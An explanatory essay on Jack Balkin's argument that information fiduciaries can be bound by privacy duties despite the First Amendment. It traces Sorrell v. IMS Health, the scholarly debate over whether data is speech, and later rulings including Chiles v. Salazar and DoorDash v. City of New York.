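# Jack Balkin on whether data flows are speech and what the First Amendment lets privacy law do

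## What did Sorrell v. IMS Health decide, and did it say that data is speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids government to abridge the freedom of speech. Privacy laws govern what companies may do with the facts they hold about people. If selling a database counts as speech, a law that stops the sale restricts speech, and the company can ask a court to strike the law down. In Sorrell v. IMS Health, a 2011 case about pharmacy records, the US Supreme Court came close to saying that such a sale is speech. Jack Balkin, a constitutional law scholar at Yale Law School, argued in a 2014 blog post and a 2016 article, "Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment", that government may still limit how companies use and disclose personal data, because some companies have a relationship of trust with their users, as doctors do with patients and lawyers do with clients.

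### How hard courts look at a speech law

Whether a court upholds a law depends largely on how closely it examines the law. For ordinary economic regulation, judges ask only whether the legislature had some rational basis for acting, and nearly every law passes. Few laws survive strict scrutiny, the most demanding test. It requires the government to show that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it, meaning that no available alternative would restrict less speech.

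Intermediate scrutiny lies between these two. For commercial speech, such as advertising, courts apply a four-step test from Central Hudson, a 1980 case. They ask whether the speech concerns lawful activity and is not misleading, whether the government has a substantial interest, whether the law directly advances that interest, and whether the law's means reasonably fit its end.

The test a court applies depends largely on what the law singles out. A law is content-based if it singles out a subject, as a ban on billboards about elections does, and viewpoint-based if it singles out a position, as a ban on billboards that criticize the mayor does. Courts distrust viewpoint-based laws most because they put the government on one side of an argument.

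### Vermont's law

When pharmacies in the United States fill a prescription, they must record which doctor wrote it. Many sell these records to data-mining companies such as IMS Health, which analyze them and sell the results to drug manufacturers. The manufacturers use this analysis in "detailing," in which sales representatives visit doctors in their offices to promote particular drugs. A representative who knows what a doctor already prescribes can tailor the pitch. Detailing is expensive, so manufacturers reserve it for brand-name drugs, as the Congressional Research Service explained in *Sorrell v. IMS Health, Inc.* (2011). Some doctors found the better-targeted visits useful, but others thought pharmacies invaded their privacy by selling their prescribing histories without asking them.

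In 2007 Vermont passed a statute restricting the sale and use of records that identified the prescribing doctor. Unless the doctor consented, pharmacies, insurers and similar bodies could not sell these records or let anyone use them for marketing, and drug manufacturers and their marketers could not use them to promote drugs.

The law's wide exemptions allowed the same records to go to health researchers, to insurers for reimbursement and to those who manage patients' care. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, Vermont could also use similar information in its own program to educate doctors about prescribing. The legislature was unusually candid about its reasons, finding that the marketplace for ideas about medicines was "frequently one-sided" and that the marketers' messages often conflicted with the state's goals. Vermont wanted to make sales talk for expensive drugs less effective,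 hoping that doctors would prescribe more generics.

The First Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Hampshire and Maine, upheld similar laws in both states. It treated the records as a commodity like beef jerky, so that selling them was conduct rather than speech, and added that the laws would pass the commercial speech test anyway. The Second Circuit, which covers Vermont, disagreed and struck down Vermont's law. The Supreme Court took the Vermont case to settle the conflict.

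### The ruling and the dissent

Vermont lost by six votes to three. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote the majority opinion. The vote did not follow the usual divide, because Justice Sonia Sotomayor joined the five conservatives, as Denniston reported for the legal news site SCOTUSblog.

Kennedy began by noting that the statute burdened speech with a particular content, marketing, and particular speakers, the manufacturers' representatives. It let a researcher or a state official use a doctor's prescribing record to argue for generic drugs but barred a sales representative from using the same record to argue for a brand-name one. Given the legislature's stated aims, he concluded that this was in practice viewpoint discrimination. Vermont argued that it was only regulating commerce and access to information. Kennedy replied that the law burdened speech directly, and that the precedent Vermont relied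 on concerned information in the government's own files, whereas here a private seller wanted to deal with a private buyer.

He then considered the state's justifications. The statute did little for privacy, because the records could go to almost anyone except marketers. It gave doctors what he called a contrived choice between consenting, which let the records circulate freely, and refusing, which still let them reach the speakers whose message the state supported. The statute could lower health costs only by making sales talk less persuasive, and "the fear that speech might persuade provides no lawful basis for quieting it." Vermont remained free to make its own case to doctors.

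Justice Stephen Breyer, joined in dissent by Justices Ruth Bader Ginsburg and Elena Kagan, considered the statute an ordinary economic regulation. *Court Rejects Law Restricting Access to Prescribing Data*, in Psychiatric News, quoted his view that the statute's effect on expression was "inextricably related" to a lawful effort to regulate a business. He pointed out that the records existed only because the government required prescriptions and required pharmacies to track them. He would have upheld the statute even under the commercial speech test, and he warned that the majority's approach risked a return to Lochner.

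That warning is among the most serious an American judge can give. In Lochner v. New York (1905), the Court struck down a limit on bakers' working hours because it interfered with "freedom of contract", a right the justices found in the Constitution's guarantee of liberty. On the traditional account, which Neil Richards (2005) retells in *Reconciling Data Privacy and the First Amendment*, judges of that period read their own free-market opinions into the Constitution and so blocked laws on hours, wages and working conditions. To accuse a court of Lochnerism is to say that it uses a constitutional right to take economic policy away from elected legislatures. Historians have since revised the traditional account, and argue that the Lochner judges were following the settled doctrine of their day. Richards accepts the revision but thinks the charge keeps most of its force. He argues that since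 the 1930s American constitutional law has rested on courts deferring to legislatures on economic matters and closely examining laws that touch political rights.

Kennedy responded by quoting Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes's dissent in Lochner, which protested that the Constitution does not enact Herbert Spencer's free-market theories. Kennedy added that it does enact the First Amendment. A post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy made a related objection to Breyer's use of Carolene Products, a 1938 decision under which courts defer to economic legislation. A footnote in that decision allows closer review when a law appears to violate a specific prohibition, such as those in the Bill of Rights. Both replies have some weight, but both assume that what Vermont restricted was speech in the constitutional sense, which is the point in dispute.

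### What the Court left undecided

The statute restricted what sales representatives could say with the help of prescription records, and it restricted the transfer of the records themselves. Kennedy decided the case on the first restriction. He compared the statute to a law forbidding trade magazines to buy or use ink. Ink is not speech, but such a law would plainly be aimed at the magazines. Vermont's statute would fail for the same reason even if prescription records were a mere commodity.

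He offered opinions on the second question but did not rule on it. He wrote that creating and disseminating information are speech and that much important speech begins with facts, so there was a "strong argument" that the records were speech too. He mentioned Vermont's request for an exception to "the rule that information is speech", but said there was no need to consider it. Lawyers call such remarks dicta. Later courts may find them persuasive but do not have to follow them.

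The level of scrutiny is just as unsettled. Kennedy called for "heightened" scrutiny and cited cases that had applied strict scrutiny. He then applied the commercial speech test and said the outcome would be the same under strict scrutiny. So a legislature cannot tell from the decision which test a general data privacy law would face.

Another passage in the opinion is more favorable to privacy law. Kennedy suggested that Vermont's position might have been stronger if it had adopted "a more coherent policy" that barred sale and disclosure except in narrow circumstances. His example was HIPAA, the federal health privacy law of 1996, which restricts disclosure in general and then allows exceptions. On this reasoning, a broader privacy law can be safer than a narrow one, which is odd because courts in this field usually want the government to restrict as little speech as it can.

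### The argument among scholars

Eleven years earlier, Eugene Volokh, then at the UCLA law school, had argued against privacy laws in *Freedom of Speech and Information Privacy*. He described a right to information privacy as a right "to have the government stop you from speaking about me" (Volokh 2000). He worried less about such rules themselves than about the precedent they would set. If courts let the government suppress facts because they are only of private concern, the same reasoning could support bans on sexually themed speech. If courts accept that privacy is a civil right that outweighs speech, they will find it harder to reject campus speech codes. Richards reports that business groups relied on Volokh's argument to defeat a privacy bill in Washington State in early 2000.

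Richards thought Volokh's first step was mistaken. Many laws restrict words without violating anyone's free speech rights. Criminal solicitation, offers to fix prices and copyright infringement all consist of communication, yet courts do not apply heightened scrutiny to the laws against them. Richards then sorted privacy rules by what they regulate. In his view, rules about collecting information raise almost no constitutional difficulty. The same is true of rules about using it, since a company that uses a record to make a decision is not saying anything. Rules about disclosure raise harder questions, but he argued that a rule about what a business may do with information it received in a commercial transaction is a rule about the transaction. If courts held otherwise, he thought, "freedom of information" would block regulation of the digital economy as freedom of contract once blocked regulation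 of the industrial economy.

Sorrell made part of this scheme difficult to maintain. Vermont's third prohibition was a rule about use, and the Court struck it down because the use was a sales pitch. In 2015 Richards replied that the decision was about discrimination and little else. On his reading, a statute that discriminates as Vermont's did would be invalid even if it regulated speech that the First Amendment does not otherwise protect. He argued that the statute was defective because it regulated too little, and that the decision did not threaten HIPAA and similar laws. This reading fits Kennedy's grounds for the decision and his remark about HIPAA, but it does less to explain why he wrote of a "rule" that information is speech.

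Ashutosh Bhagwat of the University of California, Davis, took Kennedy's remark seriously but disliked its consequences. His 2012 article on *Sorrell v. IMS Health* starts from the view that Kennedy was right about existing law. A newspaper that prints the names of soldiers killed in action is selling facts, and no one doubts that this is speech. Information is still speech when the buyer plans to use it to do something, as a reader uses a recipe book to cook. Bhagwat also denied that the sale of data is commercial speech, because a list of prescriptions does not propose a transaction. On this reasoning, a law against selling a certain kind of data is a content-based limit on fully protected speech and must pass strict scrutiny.

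He thought most privacy laws would then fail. Keeping medical and financial records secret may well be a compelling interest, but that is harder to argue for browsing or shopping habits that people share freely with dozens of companies. Even where the interest is strong enough, a challenger can nearly always think of a narrower rule. Breyer's dissent would not save these laws, because although government may require pharmacies to keep prescription records, it does not require Google to keep searches or Netflix to keep viewing histories.

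Bhagwat wanted the Court to change the law. He proposed that specific facts get full protection only when they contribute to democratic self-government, broadly understood. Laws restricting other facts would face something like intermediate scrutiny. Most personal data would get this weaker protection, while aggregate statistics and many facts about political leaders would keep full protection. Judges would have to decide which facts matter to self-government, and he admitted that some cases would be close.

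In *Is Data Speech?*, Jane Bambauer (2014) objected that both men had worked backwards from the privacy laws they wished to save. She did not claim that every trace of information is speech. If a car scrapes a barrier, an expert could read its speed and color from the streak of paint, but a city that repaints the barrier is not censoring anyone. She argued that freedom of speech includes a right to create knowledge, so the First Amendment applies whenever the state acts in order to stop people from learning something. If Congress ordered the destruction of climate measurements, no court would uphold the order on the ground that machines had recorded the data. Privacy laws restrict data precisely because of what others might learn from it, so she concluded that data is speech in every context relevant to privacy debates.

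Bambauer allowed that a privacy law can still survive if the harm it prevents is probable and serious enough. According to Rebecca Tushnet's notes, *Free Expression Scholars Conference part 3*, she added at a 2013 conference that government can always regulate the "endpoint", meaning what people do with knowledge once they have it. Sorrell again poses a problem for this distinction, because Vermont had regulated an endpoint and lost. Richards said at the same conference that "is data speech?" was the wrong question, and that it reminded him of Lochner-era judges who asked whether a railroad was commerce. He preferred to ask which kinds of regulation threaten the values the First Amendment protects.

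Volokh's position, the strictest of the four in its treatment of privacy laws, makes a large exception for promises of confidentiality. The Supreme Court held in Cohen v. Cowles Media (1991) that courts may enforce a promise not to reveal information, and Volokh extended the principle to implied promises. A doctor or lawyer who agrees to advise a client implicitly agrees to keep the client's secrets, and he thought this explained much of why the state may require them to. He was tentatively willing to let legislatures write a promise of confidentiality into other kinds of transaction, as long as a business could openly disclaim it and so owe its customers no confidentiality. Balkin also starts from doctors and lawyers, but he traces their duties to the client's trust rather than to a promise.

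## Why does Balkin think privacy law can survive the First Amendment?

Balkin's argument works even if data is speech. His article began as a March 2015 lecture at the University of California, Davis. According to UC Davis School of Law's *Professor Jack Balkin Delivers Central Valley Foundation First Amendment Lecture*, he acknowledged that lawyers have generally treated companies' use of personal information as involving free expression, though some disagree. He asked instead who holds the information and how they got it.

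He had first made the argument a year earlier in a blog post, *Information Fiduciaries in the Digital Age* (2014). The basic idea was older. Ian Kerr suggested in 2001 that some online services are fiduciaries toward their users, and Daniel Solove argued in 2004 that companies which collect personal data should be too, as Solove recounts on his TeachPrivacy blog. Balkin connected the idea to the First Amendment. His reasoning has six steps:

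1. Collecting, using and selling personal data may count as speech.
2. The First Amendment gives its strongest protection to public discourse, the speech addressed to the public through which people form opinions.
3. What a client tells a doctor or lawyer in confidence is not public discourse, so the state may forbid the doctor or lawyer to disclose it or use it against the client.
4. The state may do this because the client has to trust the professional, whatever the information is about.
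5. Users have to trust many online companies for much the same reasons.
6. The state may therefore place similar duties on those companies, provided that the duties suit the service each one offers.

### What Sorrell leaves open

Balkin reads Sorrell narrowly. In *The First Amendment in the Second Gilded Age* (2018), a lecture at the University at Buffalo, he predicted that companies would attack any comprehensive federal privacy law by arguing that data is speech, and he cited Sorrell as a case they could use. In a footnote, he attributes the heightened scrutiny in Sorrell to the distinctions that Vermont's law drew by content and by speaker. On that reading, which is close to Richards's, the decision does not settle whether the First Amendment permits a statute that requires a company to keep its users' data confidential no matter who asks for it.

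The same footnote cites an older decision that is harder to reconcile with Balkin's argument. In US West v. FCC (1999), a federal appeals court treated limits on the sale of telephone customers' data as limits on commercial speech, because they made it harder for the company to target its advertising. Unlike IMS Health, a telephone company deals directly with the people its data describes, so if Balkin is right, that relationship should have counted in favor of the limits.

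Like Richards, Balkin fears a new *Lochner*, and he repeated the warning in *Free Speech in the Algorithmic Society* (2018). But a judge cannot tell from this warning which data laws are valid, so Balkin turned to the law of the professions for a way to decide.

### The doctor and the stranger

A fiduciary is someone who holds something valuable for another person in a relationship of trust. A trustee who manages a child's inheritance, for example, must invest it with care and may not use it for personal profit. Balkin pointed out in the 2014 post that the valuable thing can be information. Lawyers, doctors and accountants learn damaging facts about their clients, and the law requires them to use those facts for the client's benefit.

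Suppose a doctor tells an employer that one of its workers has epilepsy. The worker can sue, and the doctor cannot defend the case by invoking free speech. But a "perfect stranger" who learned of the illness some other way might have a First Amendment right to tell the employer. Since the words and the listener are the same in both cases, the doctor's disclosure must be unlawful because of the doctor's relationship with the patient.

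Bhagwat saw trouble for most privacy laws because they single out medical or financial facts and so look content-based. Balkin avoids this problem because a fiduciary rule applies to what someone learned in a particular role. Content still matters, since Balkin usually speaks of "sensitive" information and someone has to decide what is sensitive. But the rule leaves everyone outside the relationship free to discuss the same subject.

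Balkin argued that the Constitution allows such a rule because what professionals and clients tell each other in a relationship of trust is not part of public discourse, so the state may regulate it more freely. This covers both the advice professionals give and what clients tell them in confidence. In 2018 the Supreme Court cast doubt on whether the advice, known as professional speech, deserves separate treatment, but a privacy law needs the argument to hold only for what clients disclose. Balkin cited the constitutional scholar Robert Post, who argues that the law must treat people as equal and independent when they take part in public debate, but may treat them as dependent and vulnerable elsewhere. For example, readers of a doctor's newspaper column on epilepsy can judge it for themselves, but a patient in the consulting room is in a weaker position.

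In a passage of his 2016 article that Solove quotes on TeachPrivacy, Balkin claims only that the First Amendment permits "somewhat greater regulation" of information fiduciaries than of other people. Elsewhere he wrote of "reasonable" restrictions. Neither phrase matches a level of scrutiny that courts use, so a judge who accepted his argument would still have to decide how closely to examine a particular rule.

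Volokh would explain the doctor's duty by an implied promise. Balkin agrees that the relationship usually begins with a contract, such as the terms of service users accept when they open an account. But he thinks a promise is too weak a foundation, because companies write these contracts and reserve the right to change them. If the duties came only from the contract, he argued at Buffalo, a company could remove them by rewriting its privacy policy. In his view, the law imposes fiduciary duties in addition to the contract's terms.

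### Why online companies resemble professionals

At Buffalo, Balkin named four features that commonly lead the law to recognize a fiduciary relationship. The company offers a service that depends on special expertise. It knows far more about its clients than they know about it. That knowledge makes them vulnerable, and they must trust the company to benefit from the service.

Balkin's main example was Facebook, whose users reveal their friends, habits and opinions while knowing almost nothing about how the company analyzes them. Users cannot check Facebook's work because the company keeps its methods secret, much as patients cannot check a doctor's work because they lack the training. Companies also invite trust by encouraging people to disclose more and presenting themselves as safe places to do so. Balkin therefore counts social networks, search engines and internet service providers among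 the new information fiduciaries.

Balkin argued in the 2014 post that the law enforces some professional and fiduciary duties that arose long after the states ratified the First Amendment in 1791. He was answering the objection that the amendment may have left alone the duties doctors and lawyers already owed their clients without permitting new ones. He thinks courts and legislatures should apply a functional test, asking whether a business matters so much to people's lives, and requires so much of their trust, that it resembles the relationships the law already protects.

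Balkin added that the First Amendment does not determine who is a fiduciary. Society first has to decide which roles are enough like traditional fiduciary roles, and the constitutional protections apply only after that. If a legislature could create a fiduciary merely by using the word, it could take protection away from any speaker it disliked, including a newspaper that keeps data on its subscribers. Balkin relies on the analogy to prevent this, so the strength of his argument depends on how closely a company resembles a doctor or lawyer.

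Balkin similarly concluded that the Fourth Amendment, which limits searches, should generally require the government to get a warrant for personal data held by an information fiduciary, even though the government can often get data from other third parties without one.

### Lighter duties

Balkin proposes lighter duties for online services like Google than for doctors, partly so that the duties can survive the First Amendment. In a 2016 article that he quotes in *Free Speech Is a Triangle* (2018), he wrote that the services' duties may be "sometimes considerably narrower" than those of traditional fiduciaries, especially if they are to satisfy the First Amendment.

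Balkin gave three reasons for the difference. Many online businesses rely on making money from personal data, which pays for services that users get free, whereas doctors and lawyers earn their living in other ways. Social networks and search engines also want people to express themselves publicly as much as possible, even if some of them later regret it. And patients expect a doctor to look out for them and warn them about their diet, which nobody expects from an internet service provider.

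The duties also vary among online services. Neither a search box nor size makes a website a fiduciary. In the 2014 post, Balkin distinguished fiduciary status from market power, which is a concern of antitrust law. A small company can be a fiduciary if it invites people to confide in it, and a huge company that does not may have no fiduciary duties. He admitted that legislatures and courts would find some of these lines hard to draw. Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard Law School had suggested offering companies tax advantages or legal immunities if they declared themselves fiduciaries, and Balkin thought this might help. The two later proposed a federal statute that would shield companies from state privacy regulation if they accepted the duties.

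The duties vary, but Balkin insists that, at a minimum, a digital company may not act like a con artist by winning people's trust to get their information and then using it to harm or manipulate them. Beyond that, a breach depends on what users would reasonably find unexpected or abusive. Balkin assumes that users more or less expect advertising, so Facebook may use what it knows about a person to show them a shampoo ad, but may not give the data to someone who intends to manipulate them.

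This standard leaves much open to interpretation. Users' expectations change with experience, so a company that openly abuses data for long enough may teach them to expect abuse. Balkin's minimum partly guards against this because it forbids manipulating users as well as surprising them.

Balkin also does not apply the fiduciary duties to a platform's choice of what to publish. Social networks may have a moral obligation to develop something like the professional standards of journalists, but he thinks the Constitution forbids the state to enforce it, just as it forbids the state to enforce those standards on newspapers. In his view, these companies differ from newspapers because they can watch and influence people individually, and the fiduciary duties address how they use that power.

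### The three duties and "run with the data"

A company that is an information fiduciary has duties of confidentiality, care and loyalty to its users. Confidentiality means it may not disclose their data improperly. Care means it must keep the data secure and check the partners it shares data with. Loyalty means it may not benefit itself at its users' expense.

Balkin illustrated them with the Cambridge Analytica scandal of 2018. A researcher named Aleksandr Kogan paid people a small sum to take a personality quiz through their Facebook accounts. Facebook's rules then let him collect data on their friends too, so about 300,000 quiz-takers gave him access to some 87 million profiles. He passed the data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. Facebook learned of this in 2015 and asked for the data to be deleted, but did not make sure that it was.

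Balkin concluded that Facebook had failed in all three duties. It did not check or supervise its partners properly, and it put revenue from sharing data ahead of its users' interests. He objected to how the data reached Cambridge Analytica, not to the political advertisements the firm built from the profiles. He said political advertising is at the core of what the First Amendment protects, even when it is targeted at particular voters.

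The scandal also shows why duties that applied only to Facebook would achieve little, since anyone who received its data could do whatever Facebook may not. Balkin therefore argues that the duties "run with the data." A company may share data only with people who are equally trustworthy and legally bound by the same duties. This idea dates from the 2016 article, and *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (Balkin 2020) restates it as a central part of the theory.

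### One location record, three sellers

Suppose a woman visits a psychotherapist every Tuesday. Three parties have records of her visits, and each sells its records to a bank considering her for a loan.

The therapist is the easy case because she learned of the visits by treating the patient. A law that punishes the sale of that information raises no serious First Amendment problem.

A map app has the same record because the woman asked it for directions. It does not owe her a therapist's concern for her health, but she could not use it without revealing where she was going, and she cannot find out what it does with the information. She might expect an advertisement for a café near the office, but she would hardly expect the app to disclose her therapy to her bank. On Balkin's reasoning, the state may forbid the app to sell the record to the bank, unless perhaps the bank accepts the same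 duties, in which case it could not use the record against her. A sentence deep in the privacy policy permitting such sales would probably not protect the app, though Balkin allowed in 2014 that some fiduciary duties might permit a user to consent to disclosure.

The third seller is a data broker with no tie to the woman, and the result depends on where the broker got the record. If the broker bought it from the app, the app's duties should have come with it. If the app sold the record without imposing those duties, the app has clearly broken its own duty, but the broker's position is less certain. Solove notes on TeachPrivacy that in Hammonds v. Aetna (1965) a federal court in Ohio held an insurance company liable for inducing a doctor to breach a patient's confidentiality. A buyer who knowingly helps a fiduciary betray someone can thus be liable without any relationship to that person.

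If the broker instead photographed the woman's license plate each week from a public street, nobody would have betrayed her trust, and no earlier duty would follow the data. The broker would be the perfect stranger of the 2014 post. Balkin accepted in 2018 that the fiduciary concept cannot justify regulation where there is no fiduciary relationship. His argument therefore protects the record held by the two parties she dealt with, but not the same record held by a broker she has never heard of.

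In 2020 he went further, proposing that digital companies accept fiduciary duties toward anyone whose data they collect in the course of business, whether or not that person is a user. He justified these duties differently. American law protects online platforms from liability for much of what their users post, and Balkin argued that the Constitution does not require all of this protection, so the government could demand the new duties in return for it. That bargain might reach a social network that keeps data on people who never joined, but it gives the government less leverage over a broker that publishes nothing by users and so has little need for the protection.

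Balkin has a separate proposal, which he calls algorithmic nuisance, for harms to strangers. In property law, a nuisance is an activity, such as pollution, that harms the neighbors. Balkin argued that companies do something similar when they use large collections of data to decide who gets a job or a loan. A bank may find it cheap and sensible to use a formula that turns away many reliable borrowers, because it has enough customers without them. The people it rejects are harmed, and the rejection may count against them in the next company's formula. Balkin argued that government may regulate these decisions because this addresses discrimination and manipulation rather than the exchange of information. In the example, the state could stop the bank from using the therapy visits to refuse the loan, but the broker could still sell the photographs.

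### Could the argument have saved Vermont's law?

Balkin's argument is hard to apply to the statute in Sorrell because the pharmacist's client is the patient, while Vermont's law protected information about the doctor. It is the patient who depends on the pharmacist's expertise and has to reveal an illness to obtain a drug.

Vermont could have argued that doctors depend on pharmacies too, since a doctor cannot practice without writing prescriptions, which pharmacies then record. This resembles the vulnerability Balkin describes, but the other features of a fiduciary relationship are weak. The pharmacy does not offer the doctor a service or invite the doctor's confidence, and a doctor is hardly helpless before a pharmacist's expertise. The data miners and drug manufacturers were even further removed from such a relationship with doctors. If the pharmacy owed doctors no duty, none could have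 passed to those companies with the data.

Even if a genuine fiduciary relationship had existed, Vermont's law would still have had the defect Kennedy relied on, because it chose among buyers by what they meant to say. A duty of confidentiality applies whatever the buyer plans to say, so a lawyer who may not sell a client's secrets to a salesman may not sell them to a professor either. Vermont could have appealed instead to a duty of loyalty, which distinguishes uses that serve the client from uses that harm the client. But it would then have had to show that better-targeted sales visits harmed doctors, and the legislature's stated aims did little to support that.

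A statute that followed Balkin's argument would have focused on protecting the patient. It would have required pharmacies to keep prescription records confidential from both researchers and marketers, except when sharing them for the patient's care or with recipients who accepted the same duties. It would have closely resembled HIPAA, the model Kennedy recommended, and would have done less than Vermont's law to reduce the state's spending on brand-name drugs.

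## What have courts said since about professional speech and data laws?

No court appears to have adopted Balkin's theory, but judges have ruled on two claims it depends on. The first is that the state has more freedom to regulate exchanges between a professional and a client than public debate. The second is that Sorrell was a decision about discrimination rather than about data. The Supreme Court has since made the first claim harder to defend. Lower courts have disagreed about Sorrell, and in 2026 two federal appeals courts struck down data laws as restrictions or burdens on speech.

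### NIFLA v. Becerra

Several federal appeals courts once treated professional speech as a separate category with weaker protection. The Supreme Court rejected that approach in National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra (2018), or NIFLA. California required licensed crisis pregnancy centers, which counsel women against abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The state defended the rule as a regulation of professional speech and lost 5–4. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that California had given no persuasive reason to exempt professional speech from the ordinary rules, but he did not rule out that one might exist.

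Thomas recognized two situations in which courts review such laws less strictly. States may require professionals to disclose uncontroversial facts about the services they sell. They may also regulate professional conduct even if the regulation incidentally burdens speech, as malpractice suits and informed-consent rules do. A state can require a surgeon to describe the risks before operating because that requirement is part of how the state regulates the operation.

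The duties Balkin proposed might have fit within the exception for regulating professional conduct. A lawyer who sells a client's secret does so in words, but a court could treat the sale as a breach of professional duty, much like malpractice. NIFLA did not settle how far this exception reached, and some lower courts read it broadly.

### Chiles v. Salazar

In 2019 Colorado barred licensed counselors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. Counselors who broke the rule risked a fine, probation or losing their license. Kaley Chiles, a counselor who uses only talk therapy, sued because some of her young clients wanted help to reduce same-sex attraction or to feel in harmony with their bodies. The Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Colorado, held that the state was regulating treatment and needed only a rational basis for its law.

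On March 31, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *Chiles v. Salazar* by eight votes to one. Justice Neil Gorsuch reasoned that Chiles only speaks with her clients, so the law as applied to her regulates speech, whatever Colorado calls it. He also found that the law discriminated by viewpoint, because it let a counselor support a client who was exploring an identity or undergoing gender transition, but not help a client who wanted to change in the other direction. The lower courts therefore had to examine the law far more strictly. The ruling did not affect Colorado's ban on physical methods such as electric shocks, which Chiles had not challenged.

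Gorsuch then narrowed the exception for professional conduct. In his account, a law's burden on speech is incidental in two situations. In the first, the speech is closely tied to a separate illegal act, as an offer to sell contraband is. In the second, the law restricts conduct for reasons unrelated to any message, as when a ban on outdoor fires stops someone from burning a flag. He took the fire example from Sorrell.

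Colorado also argued that states have always policed substandard care, citing licensing, informed consent and malpractice. Gorsuch found that none of these traditions supported the law. Licensing laws had traditionally governed practitioners' qualifications rather than their opinions, and the first state bill to license counselors dated only from 1976. Informed-consent rules apply to physical procedures. Malpractice suits leave room for protected speech because a patient must prove that a breach of duty caused an injury. Colorado could punish a counselor without showing that anyone had been hurt.

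Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, agreed but wrote separately. SCOTUSblog reported that she thought a law forbidding counselors to affirm a young person's identity would raise the same problem in reverse. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Chiles v. Salazar*, she considered the case easier than one about a law that restricted speech on a subject regardless of viewpoint.

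Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented alone and read from her opinion in the courtroom. She wrote that Chiles was "not speaking in the ether" but treating minors as a licensed professional (Stohr, *Supreme Court Rules Against LGBTQ 'Conversion Therapy' Ban*). Jackson relied on the same three traditions as Colorado, since licensing boards and malpractice courts have long judged practitioners partly by what they say to patients. According to Ms. Magazine (2026), she warned that the ruling threatened basic standards of medical care. A SCOTUSblog commentator asked whether a state could still forbid therapists to advise a patient to commit suicide. Such a law might pass strict scrutiny, but the state would have to prove that it does.

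### What Chiles means for confidentiality

NIFLA and Chiles concerned what professionals say to clients, and neither case addressed confidentiality. Balkin's duties govern what professionals do with the information clients reveal, so any conclusion about those duties drawn from these cases is an inference.

This difference helps Balkin's argument. Gorsuch objected that Colorado had silenced a counselor speaking with consenting clients. When a therapist sells a patient's records, the patient has not consented, and the state protects the patient by intervening. Gorsuch also feared that officials would impose an orthodoxy on medicine. A rule against selling records favors no opinion, so it resembles the neutral law that Kagan thought would pose a harder question.

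His treatment of malpractice also helps, though it might affect how legislatures write privacy statutes. If malpractice suits are acceptable because they require proof of injury, a statute that lets users sue over harm from a betrayal of trust is constitutionally safer than one that lets a regulator fine a company for any improper disclosure. But people often cannot prove that a leak of their data harmed them, so the safer statute might protect them less.

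Chiles is a bigger problem for Balkin's explanation of why these duties are constitutional. Balkin places what professionals and clients tell each other outside public discourse, but the Court has now twice refused to give speech less protection just because a professional is speaking to a client. A confidentiality rule also does not fit easily into Gorsuch's account of incidental burdens. The disclosure itself is the offense, so there is no separate illegal act, and the state forbids it because of what the listener would learn.

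That leaves history as the most likely support. Doctors and lawyers have kept their clients' secrets for centuries, and a court could accept their duty as a separate tradition. Online companies are in a weaker position, because Gorsuch refused to combine several specific traditions into one broad one and counted the recency of counselor licensing against Colorado. Balkin's analogy would require a court to extend a duty from old professions to search engines and social networks. Balkin points out that some accepted fiduciary duties are newer than the First Amendment, but a judge who follows Chiles may give that little weight. Volokh's alternative, under which courts enforce a promise of confidentiality, depends less on professional status, so Chiles weakens it little.

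### Early rulings on data laws

The first courts to apply Sorrell to ordinary privacy laws read it narrowly. The Fair Credit Reporting Act, the federal law on credit and background checks, generally bars reporting agencies from including arrests more than seven years old. In King v. General Information Services (2012), a company accused of reporting such an arrest argued that Sorrell made this rule unconstitutional. A federal trial judge in Pennsylvania applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the rule.

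The judge in King went further than Balkin's theory requires, letting Congress restrict what a background-check company could report even though the company works for the employer and has no relationship of trust with the job applicant.

ACA Connects v. Frey (2020) is closer to Balkin's central case. Maine had barred internet service providers from using, selling or disclosing their customers' personal data without express consent. Trade associations for the providers objected that the law restricted the providers' speech and singled them out, since it did not cover companies such as Google and Facebook. A federal trial judge applied intermediate scrutiny and refused to strike the law down on the pleadings. The ruling did not depend on whether the providers were fiduciaries in Balkin's sense.

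Trial judges' decisions do not bind other courts. But the two cases show that a privacy law can survive even when the judge assumes it restricts speech, as long as the judge uses the more lenient test.

### DoorDash v. City of New York

New York City's dispute with food delivery companies began with a law that forced them to share data. When a customer orders through DoorDash, the company learns their full name, phone number, email address and delivery address. The restaurant usually sees only a first name, a last initial and the order. Under DoorDash's standard contract, customer data belongs to DoorDash, which can use it to advertise other restaurants to the same customer.

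Restaurants complained that they could not leave a platform without losing touch with their customers. In 2021 the city required platforms to give a restaurant, on request, the details of everyone who had ordered from it. The law presumed that customers consented unless they opted out, which they could do only for one order at a time. DoorDash, Grubhub and Uber Eats sued, arguing that the city was compelling them to speak.

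On August 5, 2026, the Second Circuit ruled for the companies in *DoorDash, Inc. v. City of New York*. The same court had struck down Vermont's law before *Sorrell* reached the Supreme Court. On appeal, the city did not contest that its law regulated speech. It argued only about which test applied and whether the law passed it.

The city wanted the court to use the lenient test for laws that require a business to state facts about its own products, such as the calories in a meal. The court refused because a customer's phone number is a fact about the customer, not the delivery service. It applied intermediate scrutiny instead. The companies had asked for strict scrutiny, but the court did not need to decide whether strict scrutiny applied, because the law failed intermediate scrutiny.

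The law failed the last step of Central Hudson, which requires a reasonable fit. The city could have limited sharing to customers who agreed, as Uber Eats already did under some of its contracts. It could also have let a single refusal stand until the customer withdrew it. The city argued that either change would give restaurants less data. The court rejected this argument because customer data was "the very speech being compelled", so any lighter rule would produce less of it. The city had offered no evidence that restaurants needed data from customers who had not agreed to share it.

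Judge Park went further in a separate opinion in *DoorDash, Inc. v. City of New York* (Park, 2026). He thought the law would have failed even with better consent rules, because its only purpose was to help restaurants compete with the platforms. He added that the law would harm consumers by exposing their personal information.

The decision protected privacy, but a company could use its reasoning to challenge a privacy law, arguing that if handing over a customer list is speech when a city requires it, it is also speech when a state forbids it. The decision is weak authority for that argument because the city conceded that handing over the list was speech, and nobody argued the question. Kennedy's remarks about information in Sorrell were dicta, but the decision shows that lawyers and judges have come to treat them as more than that.

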